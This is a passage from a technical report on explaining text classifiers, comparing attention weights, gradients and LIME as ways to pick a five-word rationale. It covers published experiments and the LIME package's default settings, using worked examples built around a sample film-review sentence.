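The first test is to retrain the classifier with equal weight on every word. If it performs just as well, attention was unnecessary, and there is little point in using the weights to explain the classifier. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. It hardly fell on SST (0.831 to 0.822), AG News (0.964 to 0.960) or 20 Newsgroups (0.942 to 0.934). Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups for this reason. The small drop on 20 Newsgroups also weakens one of Jain and Wallace's most striking results, since their correlations were lowest on that dataset.

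Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, so two runs on the same data can produce different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks with different seeds to see how much variation is normal. The weights changed surprisingly little on SST. They varied a great deal on the diabetes records without a diabetes label, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there are less remarkable. A user can run the same check on a five-word list, but a changed list doesn't necessarily mean the weights explain the decision poorly, because the retrained network may rely on different words.

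The third test puts the recurrent network's attention weights, unchanged, into a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights carry information about which words matter, they should help the simpler network. The first three rows of the table show that they worked better than equal weights and better than weights the simpler network learned itself.

| Weights used in the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
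|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

**Adversarial training.** For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second recurrent network to imitate the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the first one's. This addresses their own objection, because a single network has to produce the alternative weights for every text. They measured the difference in weights on a scale from 0, for identical weights, to about 0.69, for no overlap. On all four datasets, they found networks with an average difference above 0.4 that classified about as well as the originals. The predicted probabilities differed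 by 0.014 to 0.036 on average.

Alternative weights therefore exist even under the stricter rules, although they are less extreme than those from the text-by-text search. On SST, the weights could move almost as far as Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted without affecting the predictions. They argue that the alternatives are inferior mainly because, on three of the four datasets, the simpler network did much worse with them than with the original weights (last row of the table). They attribute the exception, anaemia, partly to its skewed classes and partly to alternative weights that stayed closer to the originals.

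Other researchers have since found that developers can deliberately train attention to give a misleading picture of what a model uses.

### What the reply means for a five-word list

The frozen-weights test shows that attention weights are not arbitrary. On tasks where the classifier needs attention, words with high weights tend to be informative about the class. A list of the five words with the highest weights is therefore a reasonable first hint about which words are informative, and may be enough for someone exploring a dataset.

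The test is much weaker evidence that the five words produced a particular decision. It measures accuracy over a whole dataset, in a different classifier from the one being explained. The recurrent network also computed the weights after processing the full text, so they can carry information about context that the simpler network could not have obtained on its own. The weights might help the simpler network for that reason, rather than because they mark the words the recurrent network relied on.

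The adversarial networks don't prove that the list is unfaithful, because two networks can make the same prediction through different computations. Two different lists could then both be faithful, each to its own network. The result does rule out treating the list as the only possible account of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that it should make researchers hesitate if they want attention to provide "one true, faithful interpretation". The strongest evidence against the list is still its low correlation with gradients and deletions, which their reply doesn't refute.

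### How context separates the weight from the word

Serrano and Smith's comparison of network designs suggests that attention weights reflect the decision less well when each word's vector also contains information from other words. Besides recurrent networks, they tested networks whose vectors contain information only from a few neighbouring words, and networks whose vectors contain none from other words. With a single attention layer over the words, the predicted class changed after far fewer removals in the networks with only nearby context than in the recurrent networks, and after fewer still in the networks without context. In the networks without context, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace suspect the same cause, and the high correlations in the last column of their table are consistent with it.

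In the running example, the recurrent network's two passes may have carried information about "dull" into all nine other vectors. Setting the weight on the vector for "dull" to zero doesn't remove that information, so the classifier may still label the review negative even if "dull" was the only reason for its decision. Also, if the vector for "was" contains the information about "dull", a high weight on that vector would put "was" in the rationale even though the word itself contributed nothing.

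Deleting "dull" from the text removes all the copies at once. This is why leave-one-out importance can differ so much from the effect of setting an attention weight to zero, and why leave-one-out is the better check for claims about words.

A designer could avoid the problem by using a network without context, but would lose some accuracy. In Serrano and Smith's networks with one attention layer, the versions without context were 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones.

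### What the weight leaves out, even without mixing

Mixing isn't the only problem. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau worked out what attention, gradients and LIME each measure in a classifier small enough to analyse exactly. It has one attention layer and a linear output layer, and no earlier layer blends the words. With a single head, its output is

f = Σₜ αₜ sₜ, with sₜ = Wₒ vₜ

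where αₜ is the attention weight from the classification token to token t, vₜ is that token's value vector, and Wₒ contains the weights of the output layer. The number sₜ is the direction and strength of the token's push on the result. A positive f means a favourable review, and a negative f an unfavourable one.

The attention explanation reports αₜ and ignores sₜ. Suppose this small classifier gives the five main words of the running sentence the same weights as in the earlier BERT example, and the remaining words have no effect:

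| Word | Attention αₜ | Push sₜ | Contribution αₜsₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.30 | −2 | −0.60 |
| good | 0.24 | +1 | +0.24 |
| acting | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| plot | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0.08 | −5 | −0.40 |

The output is −0.76, so the classifier labels the review unfavourable. The word "not" has the lowest attention weight of the five words, below two that contribute nothing to the output, but it contributes the second most to the unfavourable label. The word "good" counts against that label.

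The gradient for token t does take the output layer into account. For one head, it is

αₜ [Wᵥᵀ Wₒᵀ + (sₜ − f) Wₖᵀ q / √d]

Here Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce the values and keys, q is the classification token's query, and d is the number of entries in the query. The first term in the brackets describes how a small change to the word alters its value vector, and the second describes how it alters the attention the word receives. Both terms are multiplied by αₜ, which explains why attention and gradients agree to some extent in a model like this.

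LIME, with a placeholder standing in for each deleted word, gives the word a weight of approximately

(3/2)(αₜ sₜ − α′ₜ s′ₜ)

where α′ₜ and s′ₜ are the corresponding numbers for the placeholder. If the placeholder contributes little, LIME's weight is roughly proportional to the contribution in the last column of the table. It therefore has the right sign and gives "acting" and "plot" almost no weight. But the formula also shows that the result depends on the placeholder. A word that contributes exactly as much as the placeholder gets a weight of zero, however large its contribution is.

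Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME provide more useful insights than attention weights. The mathematics clearly supports this conclusion for this model. The LIME formula is an approximation for long texts in which no word occurs twice, though it also matched LIME's actual output well on reviews with repeated words. It is less certain how far the results carry over to deep networks. A check on a six-layer classifier found a correlation of 0.672 between the size of LIME's weights and the average attention in the first layer, but it used only one film review.

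### Tests on transformers

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, apply a similar idea to the attention layers of large language models. They calculate a token's contribution to an attention layer's output by multiplying three numbers:

contribution = attention weight × (length of the token's value vector / length of the output vector) × cosine of the angle between them

Here, "value vector" means the vector after the layer's final linear transformation. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A token with an attention weight of 0.30, a value vector half as long as the output and a cosine of 0.2 contributes 0.03. A token with a weight of 0.08, a value vector twice as long as the output and a cosine of 0.9 contributes 0.14.

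To test the measure, they blanked out the value vectors of the highest-ranking tokens and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. They did the same with the lowest-ranking tokens, whose removal should have little effect. Across four language models, raw attention was the worst of the four rankings they compared. Accounting for the vectors' length improved the ranking, and adding their direction gave the best results.

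The difference between attention and contribution is clearest for the first token of a text, which often receives a large share of the attention but contributes very little to the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone left such tokens out of their main comparison, so these tokens don't explain the poor result.

These models generate text rather than classify it, but the same calculation works for an attention layer in BERT. It corrects for what the layer does with each vector, but not for the mixing in earlier layers.

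In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) tested token rankings on BERT classifiers. One ranking amounts to the common default, which averages the classification token's attention over all layers and heads. They kept the top 20% of tokens, masked the rest, and used F1 to measure how well the classifier's new predictions matched its original ones.

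| Ranking | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.746 |
| Attention | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.897 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.845 | 0.812 | 0.928 |
| SHAP | 0.873 | 0.859 | 0.936 |

SHAP, which like LIME runs the classifier on many altered versions of the text, did best on all three datasets. Attention came behind both alternatives every time, but it was clearly better than chance, so BERT's weights contain some information about which words matter. Masking most of a text produces unusual inputs, so the exact scores should be treated with caution, although the order of the four rankings was the same throughout.

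The method in the third row is useful to anyone who has already extracted the attention weights. Eggen and colleagues multiplied each weight by the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to that weight, ignoring negative gradients. This takes one more backward pass, whereas SHAP needs many runs. Because the gradient is computed for a particular class, the method can also produce separate lists for the positive and negative classes, which plain attention cannot do.

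*Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports a similar gap on more models. Raw attention and attention rollout both did worse than a newer method on classifiers built from BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and Llama 2. The newer method's developers made the comparison themselves, but it agrees with the results of Eggen and colleagues.

Recent reviews have largely accepted the early criticism. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats the point that different sets of attention weights can produce the same model output. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), such doubts helped move researchers from looking at attention patterns to switching off individual heads and measuring what changes.

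An experiment on negation shows why attention patterns can be uninformative. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model that is told not to use a certain word and sometimes uses it anyway. Among the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, "Do not" received an average attention weight of 0.006 whether the model obeyed or failed. The forbidden word received 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. Averaging over heads could hide a single head that behaved differently, and following an instruction is a different task from classifying a review. But the same doubt applies to "not good" in the running example, because the weight on "not" doesn't show whether the classifier took the negation into account.

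## Extracting a rationale with LIME

Deleting "not" and seeing how the output changes is a more direct way to test whether the classifier took the word into account. LIME runs thousands of such tests on a single text, usually deleting several words at once, and summarises the results as one number per word. Most people run it with the Python package that Ribeiro released alongside the 2016 paper. The package differs from the paper in a few ways that affect which words end up in a rationale.

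### Deleting words and querying the classifier

LIME starts by listing the distinct words in the text. The running sentence has ten tokens but only eight distinct words, because "the" and "was" each occur twice. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes how the package creates each altered text. LIME draws a number from 1 to the number of distinct words, with every number equally likely, then picks that many words at random and deletes them everywhere they occur, so picking "the" removes two tokens. On average, an altered version of the running sentence lacks 4.5 of the eight words.

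LIME works with whole words, so there are no word pieces to merge afterwards. But it splits text into words crudely. According to the LIME package's documentation, it splits at every run of characters other than letters, digits and underscores, so "wasn't" becomes two words, "wasn" and "t". Punctuation stays in every altered text and never gets a number of its own. With the default settings, LIME therefore couldn't have identified the exclamation marks as the reason for a decision about the altered film reviews described earlier.

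The user supplies a function that takes a list of texts and returns a probability for each class. According to its source code, LIME by default passes this function 5,000 texts in one call, the original and 4,999 altered versions. With a BERT-type classifier, the function may run out of memory unless it splits the texts into batches.

For a short text, most of these queries are repeats. There are only 255 ways to delete one or more of eight words, so each single-word deletion would occur about 78 times, and about 625 of the altered texts would contain no words at all. The package doesn't check for repeats, but a user who pays per query could store the outputs and send only 256 different texts. If a review has 200 distinct words, however, only about 25 of the 4,999 altered versions lack exactly one word, so LIME never tests most of the words on their own and has to infer their effects from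 texts that also lack many other words.

### Weighting the altered texts by closeness

An altered text with one word missing shows more about the original decision than one with seven missing, so LIME gives it more weight. It represents the original as a row of ones, one for each distinct word, and each altered text as a row with zeros for the missing words. The distance between the rows is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. If s of the d distinct words are missing, the weight works out as

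π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

where ν, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The default is 0.25. With two of eight words missing, the square root of 6/8 is 0.866, the distance is 0.134, and the weight is exp(−0.134²/0.125) = 0.87. The table gives some examples with invented outputs.

| Words deleted | Remaining text | Probability of negative | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
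| None | the plot was dull and the acting was not good | 0.95 | 1 |
| dull, and | the plot was the acting was not good | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| the, plot, was, not | dull and acting good | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| the, plot, was, and, acting, not | dull good | 0.45 | 0.14 |

A text with no words gets a weight of 0.0003, so the 625 empty texts hardly affect the result. Weighting reduces the average number of words missing from an altered text from 4.5 to about 2.7. That is still a third of the vocabulary, so LIME's "local" explanation draws on some quite heavily altered texts.

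The weight depends only on how many words are missing, so deleting "not" gives a text as close to the original as deleting "and" does, even though deleting "not" turns "not good" into "good".

The package calls the bandwidth "kernel width" and sets it to 25 by default, rather than 0.25, because the code multiplies distances by 100. The code also includes a 2 in front of ν² that is missing from the original paper's formula, so putting 0.25 into the paper's formula would give weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.02 for two, four and six missing words, rather than 0.87, 0.50 and 0.14. Reducing the bandwidth to 0.1 in the package's formula would give 0.41, 0.01 and almost 0. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, so anyone reporting a LIME explanation should state the value they used.

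### Fitting a simple model

LIME now has 5,000 rows of ones and zeros, a probability for each and a weight for each. It fits a simple model, the surrogate, that predicts the probabilities from the rows. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a text x as the surrogate that minimises the sum of two terms:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the classifier's probability for one class, and G is the family of surrogates under consideration. L measures how unfaithful a surrogate g is to the classifier near x, and Ω measures how complex g is. The definition allows for several kinds of surrogate. G could contain decision trees, for example, with Ω depending on their depth. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models, which add up one coefficient for each word present, and a weighted squared loss:

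L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the texts z, and z′ is the row of ones and zeros for z. The complexity term Ω is 0 if at most K words have a non-zero coefficient and infinite otherwise, so the surrogate can never use more than K words. Ribeiro and colleagues kept K constant in their experiments but suggest that it could vary with the text or with how much the user can take in.

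The limit makes the exact best surrogate hard to find. There are 56 ways to choose five words from eight, but about 2.5 billion ways to choose five from 200. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore choose the words with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. A strong penalty removes every word, and words enter the model as the penalty weakens. The procedure uses this sequence to select K words. Because the lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, the procedure then refits the K words by least squares without the penalty.

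The package offers the lasso only as an option. By default, its selection rule depends on K:

- If K is 6 or less, the package uses forward selection. It starts with no words and repeatedly adds the word that most improves the fit.
- If K is 7 or more, it fits all the words at once and keeps the K words with the largest coefficients, ignoring their signs.

LIME therefore uses forward selection when a user asks for five words and the other rule when the user accepts the default of ten. The two rules can choose different words, so a five-word explanation may differ from the top five words of a ten-word one. Forward selection takes more computing, with 30 small regressions to choose five words from eight and 990 to choose five from 200, but it doesn't query the classifier again.

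After selecting the words, the package fits them again, as the copy of its code in TensorWatch's *def explain_instance_with_data()* shows. It uses ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients by penalizing their squares but doesn't set them to zero. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the penalty's default strength of 1 is negligible with 5,000 altered texts and a few dozen distinct words. With only 100 texts, however, it would shrink the coefficients for the running sentence by roughly a tenth.

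Along with the coefficients, the package returns an intercept, the surrogate's prediction for the original text, and R². R² measures local fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate matches the classifier on altered versions of the text. It is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting their average.

Mistakes in the selection step are easy to miss. The Korean tutorial *LIME with code* rebuilds the procedure for a newsgroup post with 51 distinct words. Its code is supposed to select the ten words with the highest coefficients, but it sorts them by position instead, so it always keeps the last ten words on the list. The output still looks like a normal explanation, with "your" and "Sorry" at the top and a positive or negative number for each word. The R² of 0.79 is high but means little, because the procedure fits ten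 coefficients to only ten texts.

### Reading and ranking the coefficients

Suppose LIME produces these coefficients for the negative class in the running example, with an intercept of 0.37:

| dull | not | acting | plot | and | was | the | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |

With all eight words present, the surrogate predicts 0.37 + 0.56 = 0.93, close to the classifier's 0.95. For "dull good", it predicts 0.37 + 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.61, but the classifier's output in the earlier table was 0.45. The squared error is 0.026, but the text's weight of 0.14 reduces its share of the loss to about 0.003. The fit can therefore leave a larger error on such a text if that reduces the error on closer ones.

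The coefficients are in units of probability, so a reader can use them, unlike attention weights, to predict how much deleting a word will change the classifier's output, and then test the prediction. In the blog post *LIME* (2016), a random forest, which is a classifier made of many decision trees, gave a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. The coefficients for "Host" and "NNTP", two words from the message header, were 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both should reduce the probability to about 0.31, and the blog post reports that it did.

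To get a rationale of five words, the user still has to decide what to do with negative coefficients. The package ranks words by the size of their coefficients, ignoring the sign. Ranking them by their support for the class gives a different list:

| Rank | By size | By support for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dull (0.30) | dull (0.30) |
| 2 | not (0.22) | not (0.22) |
| 3 | good (−0.06) | acting (0.05) |
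| 4 | acting (0.05) | plot (0.04) |
| 5 | plot (0.04) | and (0.01) |

If a program shows the first list without signs, readers will think "good" is one of the classifier's reasons for calling the review negative, even though its coefficient counts against that class. Even the sign can mislead, because "good" in this example supports the negative class when "not" is present and opposes it when "not" is missing. A linear surrogate has to average the two effects into one number. The second list has no words that count against the negative class, but it includes "and", whose coefficient of 0.01 is too small to be worth reporting. Only two of the eight words have much effect, and readers can't see this from a list of five unless it includes the coefficients.

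Keeping words of both signs is useful for finding faults in a classifier, since a large weight in the wrong direction may be a fault. Keeping only words that support the predicted class is better for comparison with human highlights, because annotators mark reasons for a label. The choice also affects tests that delete the rationale and measure the fall in probability. According to the surrogate, deleting the first list would lower the probability by 0.55 and deleting the second would lower it by 0.62. The first fall is smaller because removing "good" raises the probability.

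The package's image function has a setting, on by default, that keeps only the regions supporting the class. The text function has no such setting, so the user has to filter the list. Asking for five words and then removing the negative ones would probably leave only four, since "good" has the third-largest coefficient. It is better to ask for more than five words, remove the negative ones, and then cut the list to five.

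### Choosing which class to explain

LIME explains one class at a time. With two classes, switching from one to the other only flips the signs of the word coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau show that LIME's coefficients for the sum of two functions equal the sum of its coefficients for each function. The negative and positive probabilities always add up to 1, and every word has a coefficient of 0 for a constant function, so each word's two coefficients must add up to 0. For the positive class, "dull" would get −0.30 instead of 0.30, and "good" would get 0.06 instead of −0.06.

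This makes the package's default setting risky. It always explains the class with index 1, which is the second class because indexing starts at 0. If a sentiment classifier lists its classes as negative and positive, the default explains the positive class even when the classifier predicts negative. A program that keeps only supporting words would then return "good" as the entire rationale for a negative prediction. Setting "top_labels" to 1 makes the package explain the most probable class instead.

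With three or more classes, the lists can differ in more than their signs. In a classifier that sorts posts into hateful, offensive and normal, an insult might lower the probability of "normal" while raising the other two by different amounts. Explaining both of the two most probable classes can show what separates them. This requires no further queries, because the classifier has already returned every class's probability for every altered text.

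### Deleting or masking a word

By default, the package deletes words and treats all occurrences of a word as one. This can go wrong in a review such as "a good plot, but the acting was not good", where the two instances of "good" have opposite meanings but share one coefficient. The alternative setting treats each position separately and replaces each removed word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". The running example sentence would then have ten coefficients instead of eight.

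The documentation recommends the alternative only if the classifier uses word order. BERT and recurrent networks both do, so the advice favors the alternative for the classifiers in this report's examples. But "UNKWORDZ" is a poor placeholder for BERT, whose tokenizer would split the unfamiliar string into pieces. BERT's own mask token is a more natural choice, since the model learned in pretraining that it stands for a hidden word. ferret, a toolkit for explaining transformers, masks tokens by default when it runs LIME. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* contains another wrapper around the same package, and that wrapper treats positions separately by default. Two people who say they ran LIME with the default settings may therefore have altered the text in different ways.

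Both options do more than remove a word's influence. Deleting "dull" leaves "the plot was and the acting was not good", which no reviewer would write. A placeholder keeps the other words in their positions but has its own effect, so the coefficient compares the word with the placeholder, as the formula in the previous section showed for a small classifier. If the same words rank highest with both options, the result is less likely to be due to the choice of alteration.

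### How many altered texts to use

Using more altered texts makes the coefficients less dependent on chance, and Mardaoui and Garreau prove that they approach fixed values as the number of texts grows. But more queries take more time or money. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered texts to explain a decision by a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. At the 10 to 70 milliseconds per text given earlier for specialised models, 5,000 queries sent one after another would take between 50 seconds and six minutes. A large language model that takes half a second to five seconds per text would need between 42 minutes and seven hours. Running many texts in parallel would shorten these times but wouldn't reduce the price of the queries.

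The right number of samples also depends on the length of the text. ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, also uses 5,000 samples by default. According to its documentation, more samples take more processor time and memory but can give better results. Treating each position in the text separately adds coefficients to estimate, so it may require more samples.

Cutting the number of altered texts is fairly safe for the running sentence, which has only 256 possible versions including the original, but much riskier for a review with 200 distinct words. If there are fewer altered texts than words, many different sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, and ridge regression still returns one of them without a warning. The user can check the result by doubling the number of texts and seeing whether the five words change. Fixing the seed for the random deletions makes a run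 repeatable but no more accurate.

### When a service returns only a label

Some services return only a label, such as "negative", without a probability. LIME can still run on bare labels, but the package expects one column of numbers per class. Lightrun's *Getting LIME does not currently support classifier models without scores for LinearSVC* reproduces a discussion in which a user passed bare labels to LIME's version for tables and got an error. Someone replied that the numbers don't have to be probabilities, as long as the output has two dimensions.

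The usual solution for a classifier that returns only a label is a small function that puts 1 in that label's column and 0 in the others. Microsoft's *Source code for ml_wrappers.model.wrapped_classification_without_proba_model* does this automatically. ELI5's source code includes a setting for classifiers that return only 1 or 0.

LIME can still run if it receives only labels instead of probabilities, but it has much less information. If the label changes at a probability of 0.5, the first three outputs in the earlier table, 0.95, 0.66 and 0.70, all become 1. Only "dull good" becomes 0, and its weight is just 0.14. The labels hide the 0.29 drop in probability from deleting "dull" and "and". LIME learns only from deletions that change the label, and for a confident decision these tend to be large deletions, which get the least weight. If none of the altered texts changes the label, every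 coefficient is 0, even though the classifier may depend heavily on some of the words.

A coefficient of 0.30 for "dull" now means that, among the weighted altered texts, the word's presence raises the share labelled negative by about 30 percentage points. It doesn't measure how much the word raised the probability of the original decision. More samples help to estimate these shares but can't recover the missing probabilities.

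If a service returns only the winning label and its probability, the user should keep the probability. With two classes, the other probability is 1 minus the returned one, so LIME can run as usual. With three or more, the service returns a class's probability only when that class wins, so the user has to guess the missing values or use 1 for the winning class and 0 for the others.

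## Where LIME's surrogate departs from the classifier

LIME returns coefficients even when a linear model cannot approximate the classifier near the text. For some simple classifiers, researchers can work out the right coefficients in advance, and LIME comes close to them. For deep networks, researchers have no such coefficients to check LIME against, and the surrogate can differ from the classifier in several ways.

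### What LIME gets right on simple classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers whose decisions they could trace to specific words. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to sort reviews of books and DVDs into positive and negative, and limited each classifier to at most ten words per review. They then used LIME to pick ten words per review and counted how many of the words the classifier had used were among them. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews.

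This is good evidence, but it measures only how many of the right words LIME found. LIME returned ten words even if the classifier had used only three, and the extra words did not lower its score. Ribeiro and colleagues also used 15,000 altered texts, three times the package's default, and tuned LIME's settings beforehand.

A second test included classifiers that people can't interpret directly, such as a random forest using averaged word vectors. Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and recorded whether removing them from a review changed the classifier's prediction. They then used LIME's surrogate to predict whether it would change, and for every classifier the surrogate was more accurate than the three methods they compared it with. However, none of the classifiers considered word order.

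Mardaoui and Garreau analyzed LIME mathematically, leaving out the step that selects a few words and studying the coefficients for all of them. They first proved that the coefficients settle on fixed values with enough altered texts. The proof doesn't guarantee that 5,000 are enough, because the number it requires includes a factor of exp(10/ν²), about 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth of ν = 0.25. In their experiments, though, 5,000 texts gave coefficients close to the predicted ones.

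The second result is that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. For a model that outputs 1 if a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. For small trees built from such conditions, the words in the conditions get large coefficients and the rest get coefficients near 0.

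The third result concerns linear models that represent a text by TF-IDF values (term frequency, inverse document frequency). A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is frequent in the text but rare in the collection as a whole. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau use, it is

φⱼ = mⱼvⱼ / √(Σₖ mₖ²vₖ²), with vⱼ = ln((N + 1)/(Nⱼ + 1)) + 1

where mⱼ is how often word j occurs in the text, N is the number of documents in the collection, and Nⱼ is the number that contain the word. Suppose that 9 of 999 reviews contain "dull" and all of them contain "the". Then v is 5.6 for "dull" and 1 for "the". The running sentence has "dull" once and "the" twice, so the products mⱼvⱼ are 5.6 and 2. The division then rescales all the values so that their squares add up to 1.

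If the model multiplies each φⱼ by a weight λⱼ and adds up the results, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately

1.36 × λⱼ × φⱼ

The factor is greater than 1 because rescaling raises the values of the remaining words when LIME deletes others. It is the same for every word, so it does not affect the ranking. The derivation assumes a very wide bandwidth and a text in which no word dominates, but the formula also matched LIME's output at the default bandwidth for a text with 29 distinct words.

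These results don't show that LIME explains BERT correctly. A linear model gives "good" the same weight in every text, so LIME's estimate has a correct value to match. In BERT or a recurrent network, the effect of "good" depends on the words around it. The first two results should still hold for these networks, because they require only that the output stays within fixed limits, as a probability does. But they show only that LIME converges to the best weighted linear fit, which may still fit the classifier poorly.

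*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* extends the theory to the small attention classifier described earlier, but not to deeper networks, where approximation errors could build up from layer to layer. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a classifier is highly non-linear even near the text being explained.

### Words that work together

Negation is the simplest case of such non-linearity. The table shows a hypothetical classifier that reads only the words "not" and "good". It gives the classifier's probability for the negative class and the predictions of the best linear model when all four versions are weighted equally.

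| Text | Classifier | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| good | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| not | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| neither word | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The linear model has an intercept of 0.3, a coefficient of 0.4 for "not" and a coefficient of 0 for "good". Yet deleting "good" from "not good" lowers the classifier's output from 0.9 to 0.5. The coefficient is 0 because "good" raises the output by 0.4 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is absent, and the two effects cancel out.

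The fit statistic does show that the surrogate departs from the classifier. The squared errors add up to 0.16 and the squared deviations from the average output add up to 0.32, so R² is 1 − 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

LIME gives more weight to texts with fewer missing words, which helps somewhat. If a classifier's output for the running sentence depends on "not" and "good" in this way and the other six distinct words have no effect, Mardaoui and Garreau's theory gives coefficients of 0.53 for "not" and 0.13 for "good" at the default bandwidth. The coefficient for "good" is above 0 because "not" is present in about two-thirds of the texts, after weighting, so the positive effect counts for twice as much as the negative one. It is still only a third of the real fall of 0.4. R² is now about 0.67, which many users would accept.

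A user can check whether two words interact by comparing four classifier outputs: for the full text, for the text without each word, and for the text without both. If the words act separately, the first output minus the second, minus the third, plus the fourth equals 0. Here the result is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.8, so most of the effect comes from the combination.

A surrogate with an extra term for "not and good" would reproduce this classifier perfectly. But it is hard to know which terms to add, since a text with 200 distinct words has 19,900 pairs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that when a large combination of inputs strongly affects a large language model's output, smaller combinations within it usually do too, which narrows the search.

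### One word, two signs

LIME's bandwidth controls how much the more heavily altered texts count, and changing it can reverse the sign of a word's coefficient. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one text against the bandwidth. It was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2 (10 and 20 in the package's units). For the same classifier and text, a list of words supporting the predicted class could therefore include or omit "came" depending on a setting few readers know about.

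The invented classifier from the previous example shows how this can happen. The table gives its coefficients for the running sentence at three bandwidths.

| Bandwidth | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Actual fall when the word is deleted from the full text | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A narrow bandwidth brings the coefficients closer to the effect of deleting one word from the full text, while a wide one averages over texts that often lack the words that usually appear with it. Both are valid choices, but they measure different effects, and a reader who sees only the list cannot tell which effect it shows. Narrowing the bandwidth also makes the coefficients depend more on chance, because fewer of the altered texts carry much weight.

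Experiments on tabular data, where each input is a row of numbers, show the same dependence. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, created data with eight features and six known rules. Three features determined which rule applied, and each rule used its own set of three features. In one region, LIME's default settings picked out the features that determined which rule applied. When Zhang and colleagues drew the altered inputs from a range one-tenth as wide, LIME found the three features that the rule used.

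Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured how far LIME's predictions were from those of several classifiers. For a random forest on a wine dataset, the typical error was 0.041 at a neighborhood width of 0.1 and 0.545 at a width of 4. With numerical data, a classifier often looks almost linear within a small enough region. The region can't be shrunk in the same way for text, because even the closest altered version is missing a whole word.

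### Repeated runs and the fifth word

LIME chooses its deletions at random, so two runs on the same text can produce different lists. Words with nearly equal coefficients are the most likely to change places. In the running sentence, "and" ranks fifth in support for the negative class with a coefficient of 0.01, just ahead of "was" and "the" at 0. A random error of 0.01 is enough to change the fifth word, but it would not remove "dull" (0.30) or "not" (0.22) from the list.

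In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 altered records per run, and kept the top five features each time. Only three features appeared in the top five in every run, and even their ranks varied between runs.

Results for text are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on newsgroup posts, using a classifier that separated electronics posts from cryptography posts with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. For another, it selected words that were uninformative to a human reader. In a similar test on religious posts, the selected words varied between runs. This variation came from LIME, because the classifier did not change, but the classifier may really have relied on the uninformative words.

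More recent work has found the same weakness on tabular data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.944 between two runs of LIME that differed only in the random seed. According to *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), LIME's rankings are generally less stable than SHAP's. But in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), a statistical test could not confirm even SHAP's top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of inputs.

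More altered texts reduce the noise, and S-LIME estimates how many a text needs. Each time the lasso is about to add a feature, the method tests whether the leading candidate is reliably ahead of the runner-up. If it isn't, the method increases the number of altered inputs from n to

n′ = n × (z_α / z_p)²
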